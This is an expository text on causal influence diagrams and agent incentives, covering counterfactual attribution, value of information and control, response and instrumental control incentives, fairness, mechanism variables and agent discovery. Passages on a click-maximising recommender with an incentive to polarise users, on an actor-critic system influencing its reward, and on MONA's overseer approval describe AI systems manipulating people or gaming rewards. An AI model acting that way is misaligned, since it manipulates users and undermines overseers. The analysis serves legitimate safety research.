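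A *path-specific effect* is the effect along some of the paths from a treatment to an outcome but not the others. Splitting the treatment into components can isolate such an effect if each component starts a different set of paths. Suppose that reduced inflammation relieves pain directly and also improves sleep, which relieves pain further. To isolate the effect through sleep, sleep would have to respond as if inflammation had fallen, while the direct path to pain responded as if it had not. A caffeine pill does not help, because both paths begin with the painkiller reducing inflammation. Someone would have to divide the inflammation itself into components or find a separate way to improve sleep. Otherwise, the question combines two incompatible worlds, and no action corresponds to it.

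### Blame for a past outcome

Attribution is the third-rung question that matters most outside research. Suppose a drug raises patients' risk of an injury from 10% to 16%. A patient takes it, suffers the injury and sues. The court wants to know whether she would have been injured without the drug. Dawid concedes that potential outcomes "seem unavoidable" for this kind of question.

Before the patient takes the drug, her doctor only has to compare the two risks. Afterwards, the court has to use what happened with the drug to infer what would have happened without it, which requires a connection between the two outcomes. Between 37.5% and 100% of the injured patients would have escaped injury without the drug, by the same kind of arithmetic as for headaches that clear only with aspirin. A court that asks whether the drug "more likely than not" caused the injury could therefore decide either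 way. If the drug had raised the risk to 25%, at least 60% of the injured patients would have escaped injury without it, and the trial data would be enough for a verdict unless something set this patient apart from the others.

Some judgements about the past don't need this connection. A medical board can decide whether a doctor prescribed sensibly from the risks and benefits she could have known about at the time, whether or not the drug harmed the patient. Compensation usually depends on whether the drug caused the injury, so it does raise the counterfactual question.

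A manufacturer deciding whether to sell the drug may also worry about lawsuits. A court may reason about counterfactuals, but the manufacturer needs only the probability that the court would hold it liable, which it can represent with an ordinary chance node.

Pearl argues that a structural model lets us derive every counterfactual. That is true once someone has chosen the model, but two structural models of the drug that both fit every possible trial give different answers, 37.5% and 100%. Dawid also questions the usual assumption that only the random disturbances stay the same between the actual world and the imagined one. A structural model can help a court state its assumptions clearly, but those assumptions may determine the verdict.

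### The remaining disagreement

None of the critics described a choice between well-specified actions that requires more than a distribution for each action. Pearl called the regime approach coherent and self-contained for questions about interventions, and Richardson and Robins showed that a version of it is equivalent to their own. The disagreement is about quantities that no experiment could reveal. Pearl wants to calculate them, and his usual models assume independence across worlds to make this possible. Richardson and Robins use potential outcomes, like Pearl, but reject that assumption. This puts them closer on cross-world assumptions to Dawid, who leaves out potential outcomes until a question about a past case requires them.

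## Incentives to observe, respond to and control a variable

To choose an action, a person needs only a probability distribution over outcomes for each action she is considering. Someone who wants to predict or redesign an automated agent has other questions, such as which facts the agent's choices will depend on and which variables it will use those choices to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four notions for answering these questions in a diagram with one decision: the value of information, the response incentive, the value of control and the instrumental control incentive. Defining any of these except the value of information requires setting some variable other than the decision.

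### Value of information

Let D be the decision, U the total utility and X a variable that is not a descendant of D. (The agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it.) The value of information of X is

max E[U] over policies that may use X − max E[U] over policies that may not.

In the version of the aspirin problem where the tablets upset the sufferer's stomach, which lowers her utility by 0.15, her best expected utility is 0.450 if she doesn't know the type of headache and 0.475 if she does, so knowing the type is worth 0.025. The calculation compares policies without changing any probability table. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) likewise defines the value of information by comparing two diagrams that differ in what the decision-maker knows and when. It adds that a difference in dollar values is, strictly speaking, only an approximation to it.

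A diagram *admits* a positive value of information for X if X would have positive value under some choice of tables. This is the case exactly when X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. An observation that meets this condition is called *requisite*.

The test is *sound*, meaning it never rules out a variable that could be valuable. If X is d-separated from those utility nodes, then given the agent's other observations and its choice, X provides no further information about the utility the agent can influence, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X.

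The test is also *complete*, meaning that whenever X passes, some choice of tables makes X valuable to observe, so no other test based on the graph alone could rule out more. The proof constructs such tables. In the simplest case, X is a coin toss and the agent gets 1 for calling it correctly, so observing X raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If the path from X to the utility runs through a collider, the collider can record whether X landed the same way as a second coin, which the agent has to call. The agent already observes this record, which is useless by itself but reveals the second coin when combined with X, so observing X again raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

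Everitt and colleagues believe they gave the first correct proof of completeness. They fault a 1999 attempt for assuming that a variable must be valuable if the utility depends on it. But if the utility is the agent's choice plus the result of a coin toss, the toss affects the utility without ever changing which choice is best.

Completeness concerns some possible tables, so it implies little about the tables an analyst actually has. The graph of the aspirin problem allows headache type to have a positive value of information, but without the stomach upset the value is zero, because aspirin is better for both types. A variable that fails the test has zero value in every model with that graph, but if it passes, the analyst has to calculate its value from the tables.

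### A function for every variable

For the remaining notions, Everitt and colleagues use a *structural causal influence model*. This is a causal influence diagram in which each variable except the decision has a function of its parents and a random disturbance. The disturbances are mutually independent. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, after which the disturbances, written ε, determine the value of every variable. To set X to x, we replace its function with the constant x and keep the same ε. The decision the agent would then make is written D_x(ε). Dawid described a less formal version in 2002, called a "functional influence diagram".

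In the aspirin problem, the disturbance for relief could be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. An evening headache clears untreated if the number is at most 2, and with aspirin if it is at most 5. For morning headaches, the limits are 6 and 7. These functions reproduce the chances of relief, but they also imply that aspirin never prevents a headache from clearing. Building such a model therefore requires choosing how the two potential outcomes are related, which Dawid's distributions do not specify.

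Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form requires functions only for variables that respond to the decision. Here every variable needs a function, because the response incentive concerns changes before the decision.

### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to X if D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some value x and some disturbances ε. There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to it. If some optimal policy did not respond to X, the agent could do equally well without responding.

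Suppose the sufferer can see which type of headache she has. With the stomach upset, her only optimal policy is to treat evening headaches and leave morning ones alone, so there is a response incentive on type. Now suppose she gets an evening headache if she skipped lunch and a morning headache otherwise. Then there is also a response incentive on lunch, even if she has forgotten whether she ate, because lunch affects the type and the type affects her choice. But information about lunch has no value to her, since she can already see the type.

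The *minimal reduction* of an influence diagram is the graph left after removing the information link from every observation that is not requisite. The diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. This test is sound because some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations, and if there is no such path, setting X can't change what that policy does.

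The completeness proof uses a model in which X is like the power switch of a sensor. Normally X is 1, and the sensor shows a random sign, +1 or −1, that helps the agent choose correctly and get a utility of 1. If someone sets X to 0, the sensor shows 0 and the agent's expected utility is 0 whatever policy it follows. An agent following an optimal policy must therefore, in at least some cases, choose differently than it would have with the sensor on.

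Whether a particular model has a response incentive can depend on facts that no experiment could reveal. Suppose that half of all headaches are evening ones, whether or not the sufferer drank coffee at breakfast. Coffee may have no effect on the type, or it may turn every would-be evening headache into a morning one and vice versa. There is a response incentive on coffee only in the second case, because a different breakfast would then have changed the type and so her choice. Giving people coffee at random couldn't distinguish the two cases, since half the headaches would be evening ones in both.

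### Value of control

The *value of control* of X is how much the agent's best expected utility would rise if the agent could also choose the function that determines X. This function may depend only on X's own disturbance and the variables with arrows into X.

If the sufferer could make every headache a morning one, she would leave them all untreated and get an expected utility of 0.60. If she can neither control nor observe the type, the most she can get is 0.45, so controlling the type is worth 0.15, six times as much as observing it.

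The 0.15 is much harder to interpret than the 0.025, because it rests on the assumption that an evening headache turned into a morning one would respond like any other morning headache. A sleeping pill might postpone the headache until morning and also change how easily it clears, while a regular lunch might prevent it. As with body weight, the value depends on the method. If she has a particular method in mind, she can add it to the diagram as a second decision, with its own distribution of outcomes, and calculate its value by comparing policies. In their earlier 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that other researchers had formalised control with extra decision nodes like this one.

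A diagram admits a positive value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Without such a path, changing X affects neither the utility nor any observation worth using. For diagrams that have one, the proof constructs a model in which controlling X raises the utility, either directly or, if the path runs through the decision, by switching on a useful signal as in the sensor example.

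The 2019 paper illustrates both kinds of control with an app that recommends how many calories to eat, based on a fitness tracker's step count. More physical activity would improve the user's fitness directly. Better tracker firmware would improve it only by making the step count more accurate and the recommendation better informed. The value of control can be positive even when the value of information is not. If the app already knows everything about the firmware, learning about the designer's skill is worthless, but making the designer more skilful could have produced a better tracker. The reverse is true of dirty gym clothes, because seeing them gives evidence of exercise but making them dirty has no benefit.

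### Instrumental control incentives

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of information an "observation incentive" and a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these definitions include things the agent cannot achieve. A chess program would have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if no move could bring it about. A pilot would have an observation incentive for her altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair. Neither incentive helps predict what the program or the pilot will do, so Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives and control incentives instead. *Agent Incentives* keeps the old notions under the names "value of information" and "value of control", and calls the new kind of control incentive *instrumental*.

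Its definition uses a counterfactual inside another. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual choice had all its other effects. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X, given certain observations, if for every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

*Agent Incentives* doesn't specify whether this must hold for one alternative d or for all of them. Carey and colleagues required it for at least one. *Agent Incentives* must mean the same, because the two sides are equal when d is the choice the agent actually makes.

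Suppose, as before, that aspirin relieves headaches only by reducing inflammation. Without knowing the type, the sufferer takes aspirin and has an expected utility of 0.45. If her inflammation were what it would have been without aspirin, her chance of relief would be 0.40 instead of 0.60. She would still have the upset stomach, so her expected utility would fall to 0.25. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on inflammation.

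There is also an instrumental control incentive on her upset stomach. If she took the aspirin but her stomach stayed as it would have been without it, her expected utility would be 0.60 instead of 0.45. She doesn't take aspirin in order to upset her stomach, but the definition requires only that the decision's influence through X makes a difference to utility. It therefore includes harm that the agent accepts for the sake of something else. Everitt and colleagues mention a narrower notion of *intention*, proposed by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, which covers only the variables that determine what the agent does. They add that the 2015 definition is not fully formal and may not apply to every influence diagram.

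A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X, so X_d always equals X, or X can't affect the utility. The two sides of the definition are then equal, so there is no incentive. With such a path, an incentive arises if the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The agent chooses 1 and gets 1, but it would get 0 if X had the value that results from choosing 0.

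Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive is a natural indirect effect, so it has the same weakness as other questions about mediation. For the tablet with a painkiller and caffeine, experiments alone show only that the chance of relief with untreated inflammation is between 0.20 and 0.65. That whole range is below the actual chance of 0.70, so the incentive exists, but its exact size is unknown. If the range included the actual chance, even the incentive's existence would depend on the assumption that the disturbances are independent.

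The four notions therefore need increasingly detailed models:

| Notion | Condition on the graph | What must be well defined |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and other observations | A distribution of outcomes for each policy |
| Value of control | Directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction | Outcomes when somebody sets X |
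| Response incentive | Directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction | The choice in one and the same case with and without setting X |
| Instrumental control incentive | Directed path from the decision through X to a utility node | The utility of one choice when X has the value it would have had under another |

### Two pairs of diagrams

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues show that knowing the joint distribution under every policy is not enough to determine the last three notions. They compare two pairs of diagrams, and the diagrams in each pair have the same joint distribution under every policy but different incentives.

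The diagrams in the first pair both have a decision D, a variable X that responds to it and a utility U, but only one has an arrow from X to U. Suppose aspirin always makes the sufferer's stomach rumble and always lowers her utility by 0.15. In the model with the arrow, the rumbling causes this loss. In the model without it, the rumbling is harmless and aspirin makes her feel worse in some other way. Aspirin, rumbling and utility have the same joint distribution in both models under any policy. In the first model, stopping the rumbling would raise her expected utility from 0.45 to 0.60, so the value of control is 0.15 and there is an instrumental control incentive on rumbling. In the second, the value of control is zero, so there is no such incentive.

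The second pair reverses an arrow between two variables that come before the decision. Suppose again that the sufferer can see the type of her headache, and that she gets evening headaches on exactly the days when she skips lunch, which are half of all days. Skipping lunch may cause evening headaches, or an approaching evening headache may take away her appetite. Both explanations fit the records and every result of taking or not taking aspirin. If lunch affects the type, there is a response incentive on lunch, and eating it every day would raise her best expected utility from 0.475 to 0.60. If the type affects lunch, there is no response incentive on lunch, and making her eat it would not raise her expected utility.

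All four diagrams are causal in the weaker sense used by Heckerman and Shachter, which mainly restricts variables that respond to the decision. Everitt and colleagues conclude that analysing incentives requires every arrow to be causal. This is true for their three causal notions, but either diagram in each pair is good enough for the sufferer's own choice and for the value of information. Which diagram is right matters to somebody who might sell her a remedy for the rumbling or persuade her to eat lunch. That person could find out by trying the remedy or the lunches, and would need regime indicators only for those two interventions.

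### Recommending posts without changing the reader

Everitt and colleagues apply their criteria to a system that chooses posts for a user and is trained to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The designers want posts that match the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make users more predictable by polarising them.

In the diagram, the user's original opinions affect both a model of the user and the user's later opinions. The system observes the model, and the posts also influence the later opinions. All these variables admit a positive value of control, including the original opinions, which the system can't change. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive.

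Some made-up numbers show how the incentive works:

| Posts | Users who become polarised | Click rate, not polarised | Click rate, polarised | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Apolitical | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system shows political posts because their click rate is 60%, compared with 50% for apolitical posts. If users saw political posts but kept the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, the click rate would be only 40%. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. In this example, that incentive also explains the system's choice, because political posts would get fewer clicks than apolitical ones if they didn't polarise users.

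The suggested remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system's choice of posts then no longer affects its utility through the user's later opinions. With these numbers, the system would compare predicted click rates of 40% and 50% and show apolitical posts.

The remedy depends on how the designers train the predictor. If they use records of people who had been reading political posts for months, it will predict a 60% click rate, and the system will keep polarising users even though the diagram contains no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. This would also give the nested counterfactual a practical meaning, because researchers can show one political post to someone whose opinions earlier posts have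 not yet changed.

Removing the incentive to polarise users doesn't prevent polarisation. If unpolarised users clicked on 55% of political posts, the redesigned system would show political posts and polarise half its users as a side effect. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, a system rewarded for the time people spend arguing in the comments could learn to polarise them even with no path from their opinions to the reward.

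*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion for instrumental control to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many steps. Its proposed training method scores each action only by its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who may consider long-term consequences. The paper draws a separate diagram for each action. It concludes that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained with the new method has one only on the next state and on the immediate reward and approval for that step.

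The claim about ordinary agents is a little too strong, because the graph shows only that some model with that graph has those incentives. The claim about the new method is the one that matters for safety, and it holds in every model with that graph. However, an overseer who approves of an action because of its likely consequences is in the same position as the click predictor. The agent gains from actions that the overseer expects to turn out well, regardless of what happens later, and those expectations may be wrong.

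### Predicting grades fairly

The same criteria can show whether a system has an incentive to treat people differently. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that trains a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of her education and, in turn, her grade. Gender affects none of these.

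Gender is not a requisite observation, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. High school is requisite, and race affects high school, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to race if, for any applicant, changing her race would not affect the distribution of the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if there is a response incentive on race.

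Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. The first school takes 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the rest go to the second school. At the first school, 70% of students later get high grades, compared with 30% at the second. The university wants to predict "high" or "low" correctly for as many students as possible.

| What the predictor can see | Correct predictions | Value of also seeing race | Response incentive on race |
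|---|---|---|---|
| School and gender | 70% | 0 | Yes |
| Gender only | 50% | 12 points | No |

When the predictor knows the school, the best policy is to predict high grades for the first school and low grades for the second. Race doesn't improve these predictions, but a student of another race might have attended another school and received a different prediction. If the university hides the school, the predictor can no longer respond to race. Knowing race would now improve its predictions, however, because 62% of one group and 38% of the other get high grades. Everitt and colleagues warn that a new variable correlated with race could bring the unfairness back.

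The response incentive requires a causal claim about race, which Holland and others would not accept. In the records, the predictor forecasts high grades for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. These figures would be the same if race had no influence on schooling and both were associated with the neighbourhood where a family had lived for generations. In that case there would be no response incentive on race, and the same predictor would count as counterfactually fair. A regulator who cares about the gap between 80% and 20% can measure it without deciding between these explanations.

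The value of information can sometimes help identify discrimination without asking what an applicant would have been like with a different gender or race. Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues imagined two universities that both base admissions only on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill the places in each department, and the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, but only the second could benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. This distinction fits most people's idea of discrimination, though an outsider may not know a university's aim. The designers of a machine learning system do know which objective they trained it on.

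Carey and colleagues consider calling a decision unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and a positive value of information. The grade predictor that observes the school would then not count as unfair, because race has no value of information. People who regard attendance at a good school as a fair reason for a prediction may welcome this result, but others will object that it excuses a disadvantage caused by race. Path-specific definitions of fairness make that judgement explicit by requiring people to label each causal path as fair or unfair.

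### Agents that decide more than once

Many agents make a series of decisions, and a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for the value of information to such cases, provided that the diagram has *sufficient recall*, which the paper calls solubility. With sufficient recall, the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier, so it can optimise its decisions one at a time, from last to first. An agent that forgets nothing has sufficient recall, and an agent that forgets things that no longer matter may have it too.

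The test removes information links from nonrequisite observations one by one. Removing one link can make another nonrequisite, so the process continues until every remaining link is requisite. The order of removal does not affect the result. Earlier researchers proved that the removed links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove the converse for chance variables, that any remaining link has positive value in some model.

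The proof needs a more elaborate construction than rewarding the agent for matching a coin toss. Suppose an agent sees the coin before each of two decisions and gets a reward of 1 if its second choice matches it. The agent doesn't need to see the coin before the first decision, because it will see it again before the second. For the earlier observation to be valuable, the first decision has to affect what the agent knows when it makes the second.

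A simplified version uses two envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each containing a random bit. The agent first chooses an envelope to open. It then names an envelope and the bit inside, and gets one point if the bit is right and another if the named envelope's number matches the coin. If the agent sees the coin before opening an envelope, it opens the matching one and always gets 2 points. If it sees the coin only afterwards, it has opened the wrong envelope half the time. In that case it does best to name the other envelope and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is then 1.75 points, so seeing the coin earlier is worth 0.25 points.

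The result doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past choices. Suppose two decisions both affect the utility, and the agent can observe the first when making the second. The link between them passes the test, but the observation has no value because the agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance.

Remembering a past choice can be valuable when an influence diagram lacks sufficient recall. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees a coin toss, makes a first choice and then forgets the toss. It gets a utility of 1 if its second choice matches the coin. If the agent can see its first choice when making the second, it can record the toss in its first choice and always get 1. Otherwise it can only guess, for an expected utility of 0.5. The agent can't optimise the second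 decision separately, because what the first choice reveals about the coin depends on the rule the agent used to make it.

Lee and Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that also applies to diagrams without sufficient recall. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary for ruling out value in a wide class of graphs. Nobody has yet shown whether the whole test is complete. All these results rest on comparing policies, as with a single decision, so they require no counterfactuals. Van Merwijk and colleagues left extending the other three notions to future work.

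In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study how large the gain from information can be. They fix a decision tree, its probabilities and what the agent can tell apart, but allow any nonnegative payoffs. They then look for the largest ratio of the best expected payoff with the extra information to the best without it. If a buyer can't tell whether a used car is good or bad, and both are equally likely, an inspection can at most double the expected payoff. The same limit applies to learning the type of headache before deciding whether to take aspirin.

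If the agent forgets nothing, the largest gain from full information is always a whole number. Deciding whether it reaches a given size is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for all such problems, although there is one when the agent never confuses more than a few situations at a time. For an agent that forgets, deciding whether the largest gain from perfect memory reaches a given size is harder still. Berker and colleagues suggest that such limits on the gain could help when a privacy rule restricts what a system may know before anyone has settled its objective. If the largest possible gain is small, the rule can't reduce the system's performance much, whatever the objective.

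## Diagrams in which the decision rule is itself a variable

The tests for incentives start from a diagram in which someone has marked which variable is the decision and what the agent wants. The diagram doesn't include the agent's policy, because an analyst finds the policy by solving the diagram. This makes it hard to see which changes in the world would lead the agent to adopt a different policy. Some researchers have therefore drawn the policy as a variable with its own arrows.

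### A parent for every table and policy

A *mechanism variable* stands for the rule or distribution by which another variable gets its value. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, add one to an influence diagram as a parent of each existing variable. The value of a chance node's mechanism variable is the node's whole probability table. The value of a decision's mechanism variable is the agent's policy. If m_V is the mechanism for variable V, and pa_V are the values of V's other parents, the joint distribution is the product over all V of

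P(v | pa_V, m_V).

The mechanism variables are the same tables and policy as before, but the arrows between them add new information. An arrow into a policy means the agent might choose differently if the table or policy at the arrow's tail changed.

In one version of the aspirin problem, the tablets upset the sufferer's stomach, which lowers her utility by 0.15, and she can't tell which type of headache she has. If a share q of headaches are evening ones, her expected utility is 0.55 − 0.2q with aspirin and 0.60 − 0.4q without. She should take aspirin if q is above 0.25, so the diagram needs an arrow from the probability table for headache type to her policy. If she could tell which type she had, she would take aspirin only for evening headaches, whatever q was, and the diagram would not need that arrow.

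The graph alone shows which arrows may be necessary. A mechanism variable can matter to a policy if it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and what the agent observes. Koller and Milch used this test in 2003 to find which other policies an agent must know before choosing her own, and Hammond and colleagues extended it to probability tables. They add further arrows if the agent only has to do well on average, because she may then do anything in situations that never arise. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between her own policies form no loop. Two agents who respond to each other create a loop, which is allowed among mechanism variables but not among the original ones.

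According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a similar diagram appeared in Dawid's *Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference* (2002). Each variable had a parent that held the parameters of its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that these parameters might be linked but did not study the links, which was reasonable in a theory of medical and physical causes. The chance that aspirin relieves an evening headache doesn't change when evening headaches become rarer, but a person's policy may. In his 2014 overview, Dawid also presented his approach as a very small extension of ordinary statistics, and modelling links between policies would have required assumptions about how people choose.

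A mechanism variable is like a regime indicator with many more settings. For example, the mechanism variable for aspirin use can be set to any policy, such as "take aspirin for nine headaches in ten".

### Changing an action and changing a policy

An intervention can occur before an agent settles on a policy, so that she can adapt to it, or afterwards, when she can't. Hammond and colleagues call these *pre-policy* and *post-policy* interventions. They represent a pre-policy intervention by setting a mechanism variable, which lets the effects spread to other policies, and a post-policy intervention by setting one of the original variables while keeping every policy fixed.

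| Change | Can the sufferer adapt? | What she takes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Aspirin | 0.45 |
| Somebody hides the tablets once | No | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Evening headaches fall to 10% of the total | No | Aspirin | 0.53 |
| Evening headaches fall to 10% of the total | Yes | Nothing | 0.56 |

Hammond and colleagues write that the two kinds of intervention are essentially equivalent for a single agent with sufficient recall. This is true of interventions on the sufferer's own choice, since permanently banning aspirin would also give her 0.40 per headache. But the equivalence fails for a chance variable she adapts to, as the last two rows of the table show.

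With two agents, the difference also affects decisions. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes whether she went, but not whether she is hard-working. We assume that getting a job raises her payoff by 5 and that going to university lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy, which reproduces their results. There are three kinds of equilibrium, in which she never goes to university, sometimes goes if she is hard-working, or always goes.

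| Intervention | Hiring system | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody secretly sends the worker to university | Keeps its policy | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| A secret lottery sends half of all workers | Keeps its policy | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| An announced lottery sends half of all workers | Hires everybody | 4.25 |

The first and last rows come from Hammond and colleagues, and the middle row uses the same payoffs with a secret lottery. After an announced lottery, a degree is no longer evidence about the worker, so the system ignores it. The other rows have ranges because the answer depends on which equilibrium the players were in. If nobody normally goes to university, the system never has to decide about a graduate, and its policy towards graduates could be anything. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer these questions with a set of values, one for each equilibrium.

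Counterfactual questions require two more assumptions, one about whether the players would have stayed in the same kind of equilibrium if the worker's policy had been different, and one about how an agent randomises. Suppose the sufferer takes aspirin for half of her headaches of each type, and she has just taken it for an evening one. If she tosses one coin for each headache, whatever its type, she would also have taken aspirin had it been a morning headache. If she tosses a separate coin for each type, the chance that she would have taken it is a half. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins, which is a convention because no experiment on her choices could confirm it.

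### A test for agency

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

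Their procedure finds the decisions in a system by experiment. It has three steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** The experimenter holds every variable and mechanism fixed except two, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds.
2. **Find out why a mechanism responds.** Suppose V's mechanism responds to W's. The experimenter repeats the test after making everything downstream of W ignore W. She then does the same for V. If the response survives the cut after W but not the cut after V, she labels the arrow *terminal*.
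3. **Label the variables.** V is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism. W is a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All the other variables are chance variables.

In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

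If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse learns to choose left. It also learns to choose left if she leaves the cheese usually on the right but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose three times in four. The mouse's policy therefore responds to the mechanisms for both the cheese's location and the mouse's position.

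Next, she gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer adapts to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Finally, she makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, and the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is. The procedure correctly labels the choice a decision, the position a chance variable and getting the cheese a utility.

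Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently and have separate goals. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. The proof also requires that terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions, which amounts to assuming that only decision-makers adapt in this way.

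The procedure can go wrong when these assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share a goal, it labels them as one agent. It also mistakes an agent's decision for a chance event when that decision directly affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. In this case, the first agent's policy can affect its own utility only because the second agent responds to that policy.

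### One thermometer in three diagrams

The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out and therefore whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
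| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the middle row, the thermometer counts as a decision because the designer would have produced a different thermometer if the temperature scale had changed. Kenton and colleagues say the rows don't contradict each other. When the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which doesn't depend on the scale. When the diagram omits the blueprint, the mechanism includes the designer's choice.

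The three diagrams can agree about what would happen after any change that they all describe. When they do, the labels alone can't settle what a system "really" wants. The same is true of a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

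The test can correct an analysis of incentives. Some learning systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the reward for each action. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram contains no instrumental control incentive on the reward, even though the whole system acts to influence the reward. The test shows that the actor adapts to the critic's predictions, so it is a second agent. The criteria for a single agent do not apply to this diagram, but they apply to a coarser one that treats the whole system as one agent, where the incentive appears.

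Mechanism variables can also represent the problem with training a click predictor on past users. An arrow runs from the mechanism for users' later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and a second arrow runs from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommendation system's policy. The ordinary diagram omits this route. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism except a policy responds to another mechanism.

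### Recovering a causal model from good choices

If an agent adapts well to many changes, its choices must contain information about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an agent that makes one decision. Someone changes the environment, tells the agent what has changed and asks it to choose again without further training. Let σ be the change, π_σ the agent's policy after it and π*_σ the best possible policy. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not following π*_σ, and the theorem requires this to be at most δ for every σ:

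E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

The changes must include every *local intervention* on the environment and every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it, adding 1 to it or reversing a yes-or-no value. Richens and Everitt also assume that the observer knows the utility function, that the decision doesn't affect the environment, and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

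To apply the method to the aspirin problem, we include relief in the utility, so that utility depends directly on treatment and headache type. The sufferer knows that the share of evening headaches is 0.5, but she never sees which type she has. An observer knows the utilities but not this share. He asks what she would do if someone turned a random fraction m of all headaches into morning ones. The share of evening headaches would then be (1 − m) × 0.5, and she would stop taking aspirin once it fell below 0.25, which happens when m passes 0.5. The observer can calculate the 0.25 threshold from the utilities, so he can recover the original share as 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

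If the sufferer's regret can be as high as 0.01, she could switch anywhere between m = 0.4 and m = 0.6. By the same calculation, the observer would estimate a share between 0.42 and 0.63.

The same method can reveal causal structure. In the earlier example, the records fitted two explanations. Either skipping lunch caused the evening headaches, or an approaching headache took away the sufferer's appetite. If she chooses well after learning that somebody has made her eat lunch, we can tell from her choice which explanation is right.

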